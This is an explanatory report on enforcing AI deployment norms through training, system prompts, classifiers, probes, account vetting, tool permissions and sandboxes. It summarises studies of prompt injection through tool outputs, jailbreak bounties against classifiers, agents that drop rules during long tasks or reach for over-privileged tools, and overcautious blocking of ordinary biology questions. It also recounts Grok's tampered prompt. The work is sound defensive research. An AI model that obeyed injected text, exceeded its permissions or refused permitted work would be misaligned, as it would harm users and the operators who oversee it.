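Suppose the operator forbids exports to people who are not on the staff list. If a user asks for an answer in Portuguese, the model can follow both instructions, so it answers in Portuguese. If she asks for an export to her cousin, who is not on the list, the model cannot follow both and should ignore her instruction.

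The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to keep this order. They wrote simple tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and a short program can check whether the reply broke it. A second model, without safety training, wrote the lower-ranking message. It tested drafts on the model in training and revised them to make that model fail, so the attacks got harder as the model improved. Some tasks only looked forbidden, such as sharing a password marked in the prompt as not confidential, and refusing them counted as a failure. Without these tasks, the trained model refused far too often, and its helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

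Across 16 tests, the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, but it stayed at 86 per cent when OpenAI's own messages conflicted with the operator's. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded in 36 per cent of their assignments against the original model and 12 per cent against the retrained one, even though they made about 52 attempts per assignment against the retrained model and 33 against the original. However, people liked the retrained model's style a little less, and it won fewer comparisons with an older OpenAI model.

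One of these results isolates how much the weights contribute to enforcing a norm written in the system prompt. Both models had the same written safety policy in their system prompts, but unsafe replies fell from 6.6 per cent with the original weights to 0.7 per cent with the retrained ones.

A few ranks may not be enough for agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools and often work with other agents. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which agents mistook messages from other agents for permission to override security rules in their system messages. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a numbered privilege to each instruction, which the surrounding software could assign based on the instruction's source. This scheme also depends on training, because the model would still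 have to give priority to instructions with higher privilege.

### When users push against the prompt

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested how well 32 model configurations keep to a system prompt when the user asks for something the prompt forbids. On average, the models complied with the prompt in 84.6 per cent of these tests. GPT 5.4 reached 98.3 per cent, while Qwen 3 235B, a model with published weights, reached only 60.4 per cent. When the user's request didn't conflict with the prompt, the models passed 96.6 per cent of the tests, so most of the failures came from the conflict.

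Compliance varied widely by kind of rule. Models kept to permitted topics and opinions 93.8 per cent of the time, but obeyed rules about which tools they could call only 71 per cent of the time. They obeyed a ban on all tool calls in just 53.2 per cent of tests, the lowest rate, compared with 89.5 per cent for a ban on one named tool and 91.5 per cent for limits on what a permitted tool could be used on. An operator who wants no exports during an audit would therefore probably do better to name the export tool in the prompt than to ban all tools, and disconnecting the export tool would be better still.

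Wording also affected compliance. Adding instructions to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent on a shared set of direct requests. A stricter version that also specified the wording of refusals scored 85 per cent. However, replies that kept the rule but refused in other words counted as failures, so the drop doesn't show that violations increased.

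Users can lead a model to break a rule without openly challenging it. If the prompt forbids the word "example", one user may directly ask the model to say it, while another may innocently ask for a couple of examples. Models followed the rules slightly less often when requests were indirect, like the second (83.1 per cent), than when they were direct (85.8 per cent). For xAI's Grok 4.20, compliance fell from 96.3 per cent on direct requests to 86.3 per cent on indirect ones. This kind of failure is typical of an over-eager model, because nobody has to intend a violation.

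The researchers also placed conflicting instructions in text returned by tools, as in the hidden-instruction case. Average compliance was lower in these tests, at 69.6 per cent, and models that did well on the user tests did not always do well on the tool tests. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 per cent on the user tests and 61.2 per cent on the tool tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1 and 100 per cent.

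### Rules that fade during long tasks

Each of those tests had a single user message, but an agent may work through hundreds of messages after it receives a rule. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents still follow a rule as the conversation grows. The paper uses the name GHOST for a case in which an agent does a task safely if the rule is repeated at the end of the conversation, but unsafely if the rule appears only earlier.

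The 103 scenarios involve email, files, finance, calendars, network requests and scripts. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a data file, but to back it up first. The conversation then turns to Kyoto's literature and Bauhaus buildings. Later the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. Nobody in the scenario is malicious, and the backup instruction is still in the model's input.

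Each scenario had four versions, with a short or long conversation in between and with the rule either repeated or left out of the last request. The long conversations came to about 6,000 tokens, which is modest for an agent. The researchers ran everything five times and checked the agent's actions as well as the final state of the files. These are the percentages of GPT-5.5's runs that completed the task but broke the rule:

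| | Rule repeated in last request | Rule only in earlier message |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long conversation | 1.0 | 12.4 |

The failures came from the combination of a long conversation and a request that didn't repeat the backup rule. GPT-5.5 almost always made the backup in short conversations when the user said only "delete the file", and long conversations didn't cause failures when the user repeated the rule. Someone could object that a user who doesn't mention a backup has perhaps changed her mind, but the request had the same wording in the short conversations.

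The strict GHOST rate, which counts only scenarios where the matching run with the repeated rule was safe, was 11.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. Across models, it ranged from 6.8 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. Even much lower rates add up over a long deployment. If the chance of a violation is at least ε at every opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if ε is one per cent, the chance of at least one violation in a hundred opportunities is at least 63 per cent.

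The rules in this experiment came from the user, so the rates may not carry over to system prompts, which rank higher. Other studies also find that models follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on, though the decline varies. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of long conversations, found a steady decline even for a single rule stated in the first turn, though models still did fairly well at turn 50. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the decline is worse for prohibitions than for positive duties. By the thirteenth turn of a debugging session, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every reply but broke a ban on bullet points in 63 per cent of them. Of the four models with detailed data, all but Gemma 4 31B showed this pattern. If it holds for more serious rules, models are more likely to break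 "never export without authority" than "log every export", and an operator might do better to phrase the norm as a step the model must take, such as checking the staff list before each export.

Shen and colleagues' remedy, STAR-Guard, has two parts. When a user states a lasting rule, a model extracts and stores it with a note of when it applies, and the software adds it to any later request it covers. Before each proposed action runs, a conventional program checks it against the stored rules and either carries out the missing step or blocks the action. With both parts in place, GPT-5.5 completed no tasks unsafely, and the share it completed safely rose from 76.3 to 94 per cent.

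The researchers tested the two parts separately on Qwen3.5-4B, which had broken the rule in 31.1 per cent of runs. Restoring the rule to the request cut this to 4.3 per cent, the check alone to 2.1, and both together to 1.9. A simpler prompt reminder cut it only to 28 per cent. Repeating the right rule at the right moment therefore restores most of the compliance lost over a long conversation, and an operator can do this without retraining the model. The check does slightly better, but it belongs to the permission layer, so a norm it enforces no longer resides mainly in the prompt.

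### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, two edits to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, showed how quickly such a norm can change. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody altered the prompt of the bot that replies to posts. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change was unauthorised and instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

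xAI said that whoever made the change had got around its review process for prompts, but did not name the person, according to Neowin. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not edit them without review. It also planned a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February.

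The second episode began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. This time xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had inserted outdated instructions, rather than a rogue employee. One instruction, quoted by eWeek, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others directed it to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Within about a week it edited the prompt again because the newly released Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

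Grok's system prompt precedes every conversation, so each of these changes applied to all of its replies at once. Lucas Hansen, a programmer at the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a prompt edit can quickly alter a model's behaviour without a full update. That speed also helped xAI undo the damage.

In July xAI blamed the instructions, not the underlying model. That explanation is incomplete, because the effect of instructions depends on the model's weights. Telling a model not to worry about offending people leads to praise of Hitler only if the instruction overrides its training against such content. xAI or anyone else with the July instructions could test this by giving them to several models and comparing the results.

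### Which prompts outsiders can read

Anthropic's *System Prompts* is a dated list of the prompts used on Claude's website and mobile apps since July 2024. It does not cover the service operators use to build their own products, so a patient could not use it to check a hospital assistant's instructions about her records. xAI has published Grok's prompts since May 2025. At that time, TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* listed xAI and Anthropic among the few major companies that published their prompts.

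Besides its Model Spec, OpenAI publishes short notes about some changes to its models. In January 2026, for example, it announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" that would make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The note did not include the prompt's wording, so an outsider could compare the model's answers before and after the update but could not tell which sentence in the prompt was responsible for a difference.

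An outsider who has the system prompt can check whether it contains a rule, compare the date of an edit with the date of a change in behaviour, and run the model with and without the rule. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compared the prompts for two versions of Claude, taking the newer one from a public collection of leaked prompts. Their general advice on lists and bullet points differed a great deal, but both included an instruction never to use bullet points when declining a task.

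Outsiders who read a published system prompt have to trust that the running system uses that text and nothing else. xAI had promised to publish its prompts before the July episode, but other code added the instructions that caused the trouble. An operator can verify what text its own product uses by logging everything that reaches the model.

### Testing the prompt line by line

To find out what a prompt contributes, a tester can run a set of requests with the full prompt and mock tools, then delete the sentence that states the norm and repeat the requests. The tester can also reverse the sentence to see whether the norm holds when the prompt contradicts it. Suppose the trial assistant makes 3 unauthorised exports per 100 attempts with its usual prompt and 5 without the sentence about authorisation. The sentence seems to have almost no effect. The tester then replaces it with one saying that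 anyone signed in may export records, and the count rises to 80. The assistant was following the norm by default because of its weights, but whoever controls the prompt can override it. If the count had risen only to 8, the norm would survive a careless or malicious edit to that sentence.

Prompts often state a rule twice in different words, so deleting only one copy may change nothing. The tester should delete such copies together as well as separately. The tester should also try deleting lines that don't mention the norm, because an instruction to be thorough may be what leads the model to fetch every hospital's records. Every round should include authorised requests, because a prompt can reduce violations merely by making the model refuse more.

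The tester should then repeat the requests late in a realistic session, once with the rule restated immediately beforehand and once without. A difference between the two suggests that the rule has less effect as the session goes on. Asking the model to recite the rule does not replace this test. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models under repeated pressure to improve a research proposal could restate its constraints almost perfectly while their proposals broke them. Small samples can also mislead, because twenty runs without a violation are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 14 per cent, which is higher than GPT-5.5's rate in the long conversations.

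An operator should keep every version of its prompt, with the date and the model it ran on, and rerun the same tests whenever the prompt or the model changes. If both change at once, testing each prompt on each model shows which change mattered. A line in the prompt that once prevented many violations may do nothing on a newer model, perhaps because the developer has since trained the behaviour into the weights.

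## Checking what classifiers and account controls enforce

Weights and system prompts change what the model is likely to write. Classifiers and account controls do not change these tendencies, so a model may be quite likely to break a norm even though the system around it rarely does.

### Where a classifier can look

A classifier can score what goes into the model, what comes out, or the model's internal activity in between.

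On Anthropic's Fable models, the most capable ones it offers to the public, the classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. These checks could help against instructions hidden in a referral letter, if the classifiers cover such instructions. But an input classifier runs before the model responds, so it may block something the model would have refused anyway.

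An output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. However, a reply can be hard to interpret on its own. For example, "Yes, about 40 grams" could be part of a cake recipe or of instructions for something dangerous.

The model's internal activity consists of *activations*, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each token. A *probe* is a very small classifier that uses these numbers as its input. In the simplest version, the score at token t is

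pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

where hₜ is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. However, only someone who runs the model can get at its activations, and a probe trained on one model generally won't work on the next.

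### What happens on a hit

When a classifier fires, the surrounding software can block the request, pass it to a weaker model, or record a flag against the account. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a Fable model's hidden reasoning. It passes most other flagged requests to a less capable model, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking. Anthropic's own apps notify the user of the switch. Operators who build their own products have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, their software receives a normal success code with a stop reason.

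OpenAI has also applied this to whole accounts. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could reroute all its requests until the user passed a vetting process or the restriction expired.

A developer can also act on a hit without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a safeguard for Fable 5 that made the model less effective at helping to build frontier language models, with no notice to the user and no switch. Anthropic's help page now lists that topic among those with a visible switch. A tester who encountered the earlier version would have seen only a poor answer and could easily have attributed it to the weights.

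### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* start from a list of rules, written in ordinary language, that describe what the filter should allow and block. This list is separate from Claude's constitution. The rules might allow questions about how vaccines work, for example, and block help with growing a dangerous pathogen. A language model then writes many example conversations of both kinds, and the developer trains a classifier on them. Finally, the developer picks a *threshold*, the score above which the classifier fires.

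Developers train a filter much as they train a norm into a model's weights, except that the filter has only one job. It doesn't need to be helpful or write well, so training it harder on one norm can't make it worse at conversation.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single way past the safeguards that works on most questions in a dangerous field. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The accompanying paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that an updated version refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones (0.38 percentage points) and required 23.7 per cent more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme found one universal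 jailbreak.

### The 2026 design

The 2025 system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, and the output classifier checked answers without access to the question. Skilled attackers learned to exploit this, although their workarounds made the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these workarounds on Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other.

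Cunningham and colleagues closed the gap with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This needed 50% more computation than the old pair. To save money, they added a cheaper classifier that screens all traffic first and passes on only suspicious exchanges. Its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal, so it can be set to flag exchanges more readily.

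In the final version, a probe does the screening. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the system combines their raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The combination beats either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The probe has to score every token so that it can stop a reply midway, but each training example had only one label for the whole exchange. If a chat about gardening ends in dangerous chemistry, a naive method trains the probe to treat gardening as suspicious. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the error at each token in proportion to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the averaged score. Tokens with low scores, such as those in the gardening discussion, then have little effect on training, while confident false alarms in harmless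 exchanges count heavily.

The researchers paid people to try to get four successive designs to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a serious flaw whenever one approach got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
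|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses much less computation. If the old design added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, the new one adds a little under one per cent.

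The improvement in refusals is smaller than it appears. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. But the researchers' version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious flaw, after 30 hours, and nothing that answered all eight questions in enough detail. With one discovery in 198,000 attempts, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the old design's measured rate. A bounty also attracts only certain people. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third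 design in the table either, but experts working outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has used its own research to put probes into Gemini, Google's main family of models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They looked only at inputs and tested the probes on kinds of text that differed from the training data.

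Their simplest probe scored each token and averaged the results. This failed badly on long prompts, some of which ran to about a million tokens, because one harmful request made almost no difference to the average. The probe they selected instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ), summing over the ten tokens that end at t

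Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier.

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
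| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Misses* | | | |
| Short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks reworded by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Looking for the worst stretch of text also raises false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless stretch that scores high. One variant that kept the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every attack in the long prompts, but also flagged 82 per cent of the ordinary ones.

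The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, and its overall error is fairly similar. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error by combining the two than with either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. They used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and the language model for the roughly 8 per cent of requests in between. The researchers acknowledge that none of these methods did much against determined attackers who adapt to the filter.

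Probes can also follow the reply. Reflection AI built a probe for its Beam model that keeps a running memory of the conversation and updates its score at every token. Its training examples had separate labels for each request, action or explanation, so the score can rise with a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, against 72.7 per cent for the language model Kimi K3 reading the same text. The researchers set the threshold so that up to 5 per cent of a set of difficult harmless conversations would trigger the probe. Language models produced all the training labels, so the probe may share those models' blind spots.

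In a replay of attacks that outside testers had developed against Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. The estimate counts an attack as blocked if the probe fired at any point before the reply ended. That may be too late for an agent with tools, which could violate the norm by exporting a patient's record before the probe fires.

### Supplying the policy at run time

To change a norm trained into a classifier, a developer has to retrain the classifier. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and a journalist at Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" sent him to a weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, generating new training data, and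 retraining and testing the classifier. In the company's tests, the change cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent.

The alternative is a general-purpose classifier that receives the policy along with the text it classifies. In October 2025, OpenAI published two such models, in different sizes, with weights that anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the models label content by reasoning from the operator's policy, and that the operator can inspect this reasoning. An operator can change the rules in hours instead of weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

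This flexibility makes classification slower, more compute-intensive and somewhat less accurate. OpenAI says in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can perform better, especially on complex risks. On OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, the larger model was only 46.3 per cent accurate, slightly better than GPT-5 at 43.2 per cent. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on two other moderation tests, so a hospital might not need the more expensive version.

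The trained filter is probably the better choice for a norm that rarely changes and applies to millions of conversations, such as a ban on help with nerve agents. The firm that runs the clinical trials needs its own filter and may not have thousands of labelled violations to train one. But it could write a one-page policy for the filter and start testing the same day. The policy would be as easy to edit as a system prompt, so the firm would need to control who can edit it. The firm would also have to give the filter the staff list.

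### Ten false alarms for each true hit

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so it produces about ten false alarms for each harmful request it catches.

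In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f its false alarm rate, then the share of hits that are real is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

which comes to about 8.7 per cent here. The answer depends heavily on h. If one request in 500 to the trial assistant were unauthorised, the same classifier would produce about two true hits for every false alarm.

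Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 99 per cent of harmful requests but also flag one per cent of harmless ones. In the original million requests, it would catch four more harmful ones and flag about 9,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if answering the four might help someone make a biological weapon and the 9,000 merely go to a weaker model, but it would be absurd if each flagged request led to a ban.

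Developers set thresholds according to which errors they most want to avoid. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5's hacking classifier than for earlier models. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses when choosing their thresholds, because real attacks are rare and a filter that keeps interrupting programmers is of little use.

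A classifier that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one. In November 2026, Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard such models require. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse, so the decision suggests that it does not expect that training alone to enforce its norms against misuse.

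### What account controls add

An identity check links an account to a real person, for instance through an official document. This makes bans more effective, because without the check a banned user can open another account. Age estimation uses signals such as how someone writes and uses the product to guess whether they are under 18, and the company applies stricter settings to those it judges to be minors. Like any classifier, it makes errors, sometimes treating an adult as a child or the reverse, so a company that relies on it needs a way for adults to prove their age.

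With vetted access, a company relaxes its filters for people it has checked. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* began as a way for security professionals to do work that its classifiers might otherwise interrupt. The current version, called Daybreak, has two tiers. For individuals, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists identity verification and hardware security keys (physical sign-in devices) among the things to check before contacting support. OpenAI also considers the applicant's intended use and whether they can improve security more widely. In its coding app, approved users switch on reduced refusals for a particular request. In other software that uses GPT-6.1 Terra, a request without the right setting gets the stricter standard safeguards.

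Biology has similar schemes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company, which looks at their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for life scientists and security teams.

Vetting adds information that no text classifier has. A request to break into a server may read the same whether it comes from a thief or from someone the server's owner has hired. But vetting does little to predict what an approved person will do next, and the coordinator who is curious about her neighbour would pass it.

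Companies can also combine evidence across many requests and restrict a whole account after repeated flags. They need to be careful with heavy users, because at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests will get about one flag on average. The false alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A few people, such as security researchers whose daily work resembles an attack, may receive most of them.

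### Testing the filter

A tester should first find out which topics, products and customers the filter covers. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of what Fable 5's hacking classifier covers. The list includes malware and the theft of data from its owner's devices, but excludes cheating in games and fraud that involves no hacking. Coverage also differs between models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 passes some hacking requests to a weaker model, but not biology requests.

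The hacking list includes nothing like a coordinator using the proper tool to open her neighbour's file. The trial firm should assume that the developer's filters do nothing to enforce that part of its norm unless a test shows otherwise.

Misses and false alarms need separate tests and figures, because a filter that never flags anything is still 99.99 per cent accurate when one request in 10,000 is harmful. To measure misses, the tester sends known violations, including long requests and requests spread over several messages. Looking for misses in live traffic is impractical when violations are rare. In the worked example, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 unflagged requests to find one miss.

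To measure false alarms, the tester needs a large sample of ordinary requests and a separate set of harmless requests that look suspicious. The selected Gemini probe fired on 0.7 per cent of the ordinary requests and 6.7 per cent of the suspicious-looking ones, a difference that an average would have hidden. The ordinary sample has to be large because the rates are small. Even if the filter never fires in 3,000 requests, the true rate could be as high as 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

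A filter that catches an unauthorised request hasn't necessarily prevented a violation, because the model might have refused anyway. Suppose a filter catches 95 of 100 unauthorised requests, but the model without the filter would have complied with only 20 of the 100. The filter can then prevent at most 20 violations, and perhaps fewer, since the five requests it misses may be among those 20. To find out how many it prevents, the tester has to run the same requests with the filter off. A vetted customer may be able to approximate this test by sending each request with and without reduced refusals, though that setting may change more than the classifier.

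The tester should also log which model produced each answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or Anthropic's system sent those prompts to Opus 4.8. A tester who missed the switch would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5's weights. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. A firm that handles patients' records would have to consider the same retention requirement before testing with real data.

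Finally, each result needs a date and the name of the service the tester used. When Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August 2026, the change reached its own apps and platform first and was to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. For a while, two operators sending the same question to the same model could have had it screened by different filters.

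## Checking what tool permissions and isolation enforce

The trial assistant's model can only propose tool calls, and other software runs them. An operator can make that software refuse certain calls, whether the model proposed them because of its training, its instructions or a persuasive user.

### From a proposed call to an action

When the nurse asks about dropouts, the model proposes looking up every hospital's records. Before the call runs, a permission check compares it with the access the firm has granted her, which covers only her own hospital's records. The check could refuse the call and return an error to the model, or it could narrow the call to her hospital, which would give her a useful answer without a violation. If she were entitled to all the records, the call would run unchanged. Some checks can also hold a call until a human reviewer decides whether to allow it.

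*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a check for agents that run commands on a computer. It applies 170 rules to each proposed action and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. An action with a warning still runs. For some dangerous commands, the software suggests a safer version, such as one that lets other people read a file but not change it. If part of the check fails, the verdict is "review", so a fault doesn't let everything through. The rules gave the right verdict in 95 per cent of 300 scenarios. They did slightly better on another 630, but Yang had already patched the rules by then, so the second result is weak evidence of how they handle new cases.

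Rules like these match patterns in the text of a command and make mistakes much as classifiers do. A check that compares a sign-in with a staff list is exact and always gives the same answer for the same person and record. Its mistakes come from the list, which may still include someone who has left or omit a physician who needs the record.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is the principle that a person or program should have only the authority its task requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975.

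Operators apply the principle partly through *allowlists*, which name the permitted tools, records or destinations and exclude everything else. If the export tool can send files only to the trial's safety physician, nobody has to think of every address where a record should not go.

They can also limit credentials, the keys or tokens that software uses to sign in to other systems. A *scoped* credential works only for certain data and actions, and often only for a limited time. If the nurse's session used a credential that opened only her hospital's records, the lookup would fail for the other hospitals even without a separate check. A common shortcut is to give the assistant one account that can read everything and rely on the check to limit what it retrieves. Any tool that skips the check can then read every record the firm holds.

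Even with tight limits, a model may have to choose between several permitted tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested these choices in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. In one scenario, the task was to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools went through the personnel department's normal process, while one of the powerful tools wrote directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

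Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios while an ordinary one remained untried. The small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 per cent, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10 per cent. Models did this more often after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An operator who leaves an administrator's tool on the allowlist just in case should therefore expect the model to use it when the ordinary tool is down.

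### Isolation

Permission checks work best when the operator knows in advance which tools the model can call. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can do things that no list of tools covers. Operators therefore run such programs in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, networks and other programs the agent's code can reach. With a good sandbox, people may not need to approve every command.

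Sandboxes differ in strength. The Stack explains that containers, a common kind, limit how much memory and processor time a program can use and hide other programs and files from it. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw there could expose the whole machine. A tool called gVisor intercepts many of a program's requests to the kernel. Small virtual machines called microVMs go further by giving each sandbox its own kernel, which the hardware helps keep separate.

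Network limits are cruder but very useful. If the machine that writes the trial's exports has no route to the internet, the model can't send a record there, and nobody has to define what a record looks like. The protection weakens once the operator opens a route for a legitimate purpose. Yang points out that an agent that sends a customer database out through a permitted web connection is still operating within its sandbox.

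### Stopping untrusted text from steering actions

A check against the staff list can't stop an instruction hidden in a referral letter. An allowlist of destinations would stop an export to an outsider, but some harmful actions don't need an unusual destination.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading. Suppose the coordinator asks for a summary of a folder. One model receives only her request and writes a short program that opens the folder, summarises the files and displays the result. A second model reads the files but has no tools, so it can only fill in the summary. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it applies the operator's rules, one of which might forbid exports to any address that came from a document.

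Text in the letter could still make the summary wrong, but it couldn't add an export to a program that another model had already written. The drawback is that some legitimate work depends on a document's contents. If the coordinator asks the assistant to do whatever the safety physician requests in a letter, the plan can't be complete until something has read the letter.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, list several other designs that focus on limiting authority. Progent lets operators write privilege rules for tool calls. MiniScope works out a hierarchy of permissions and limits each task to the ones it needs. AgenTRIM restricts the tools available at each step, and Conseca generates a separate policy for each task.

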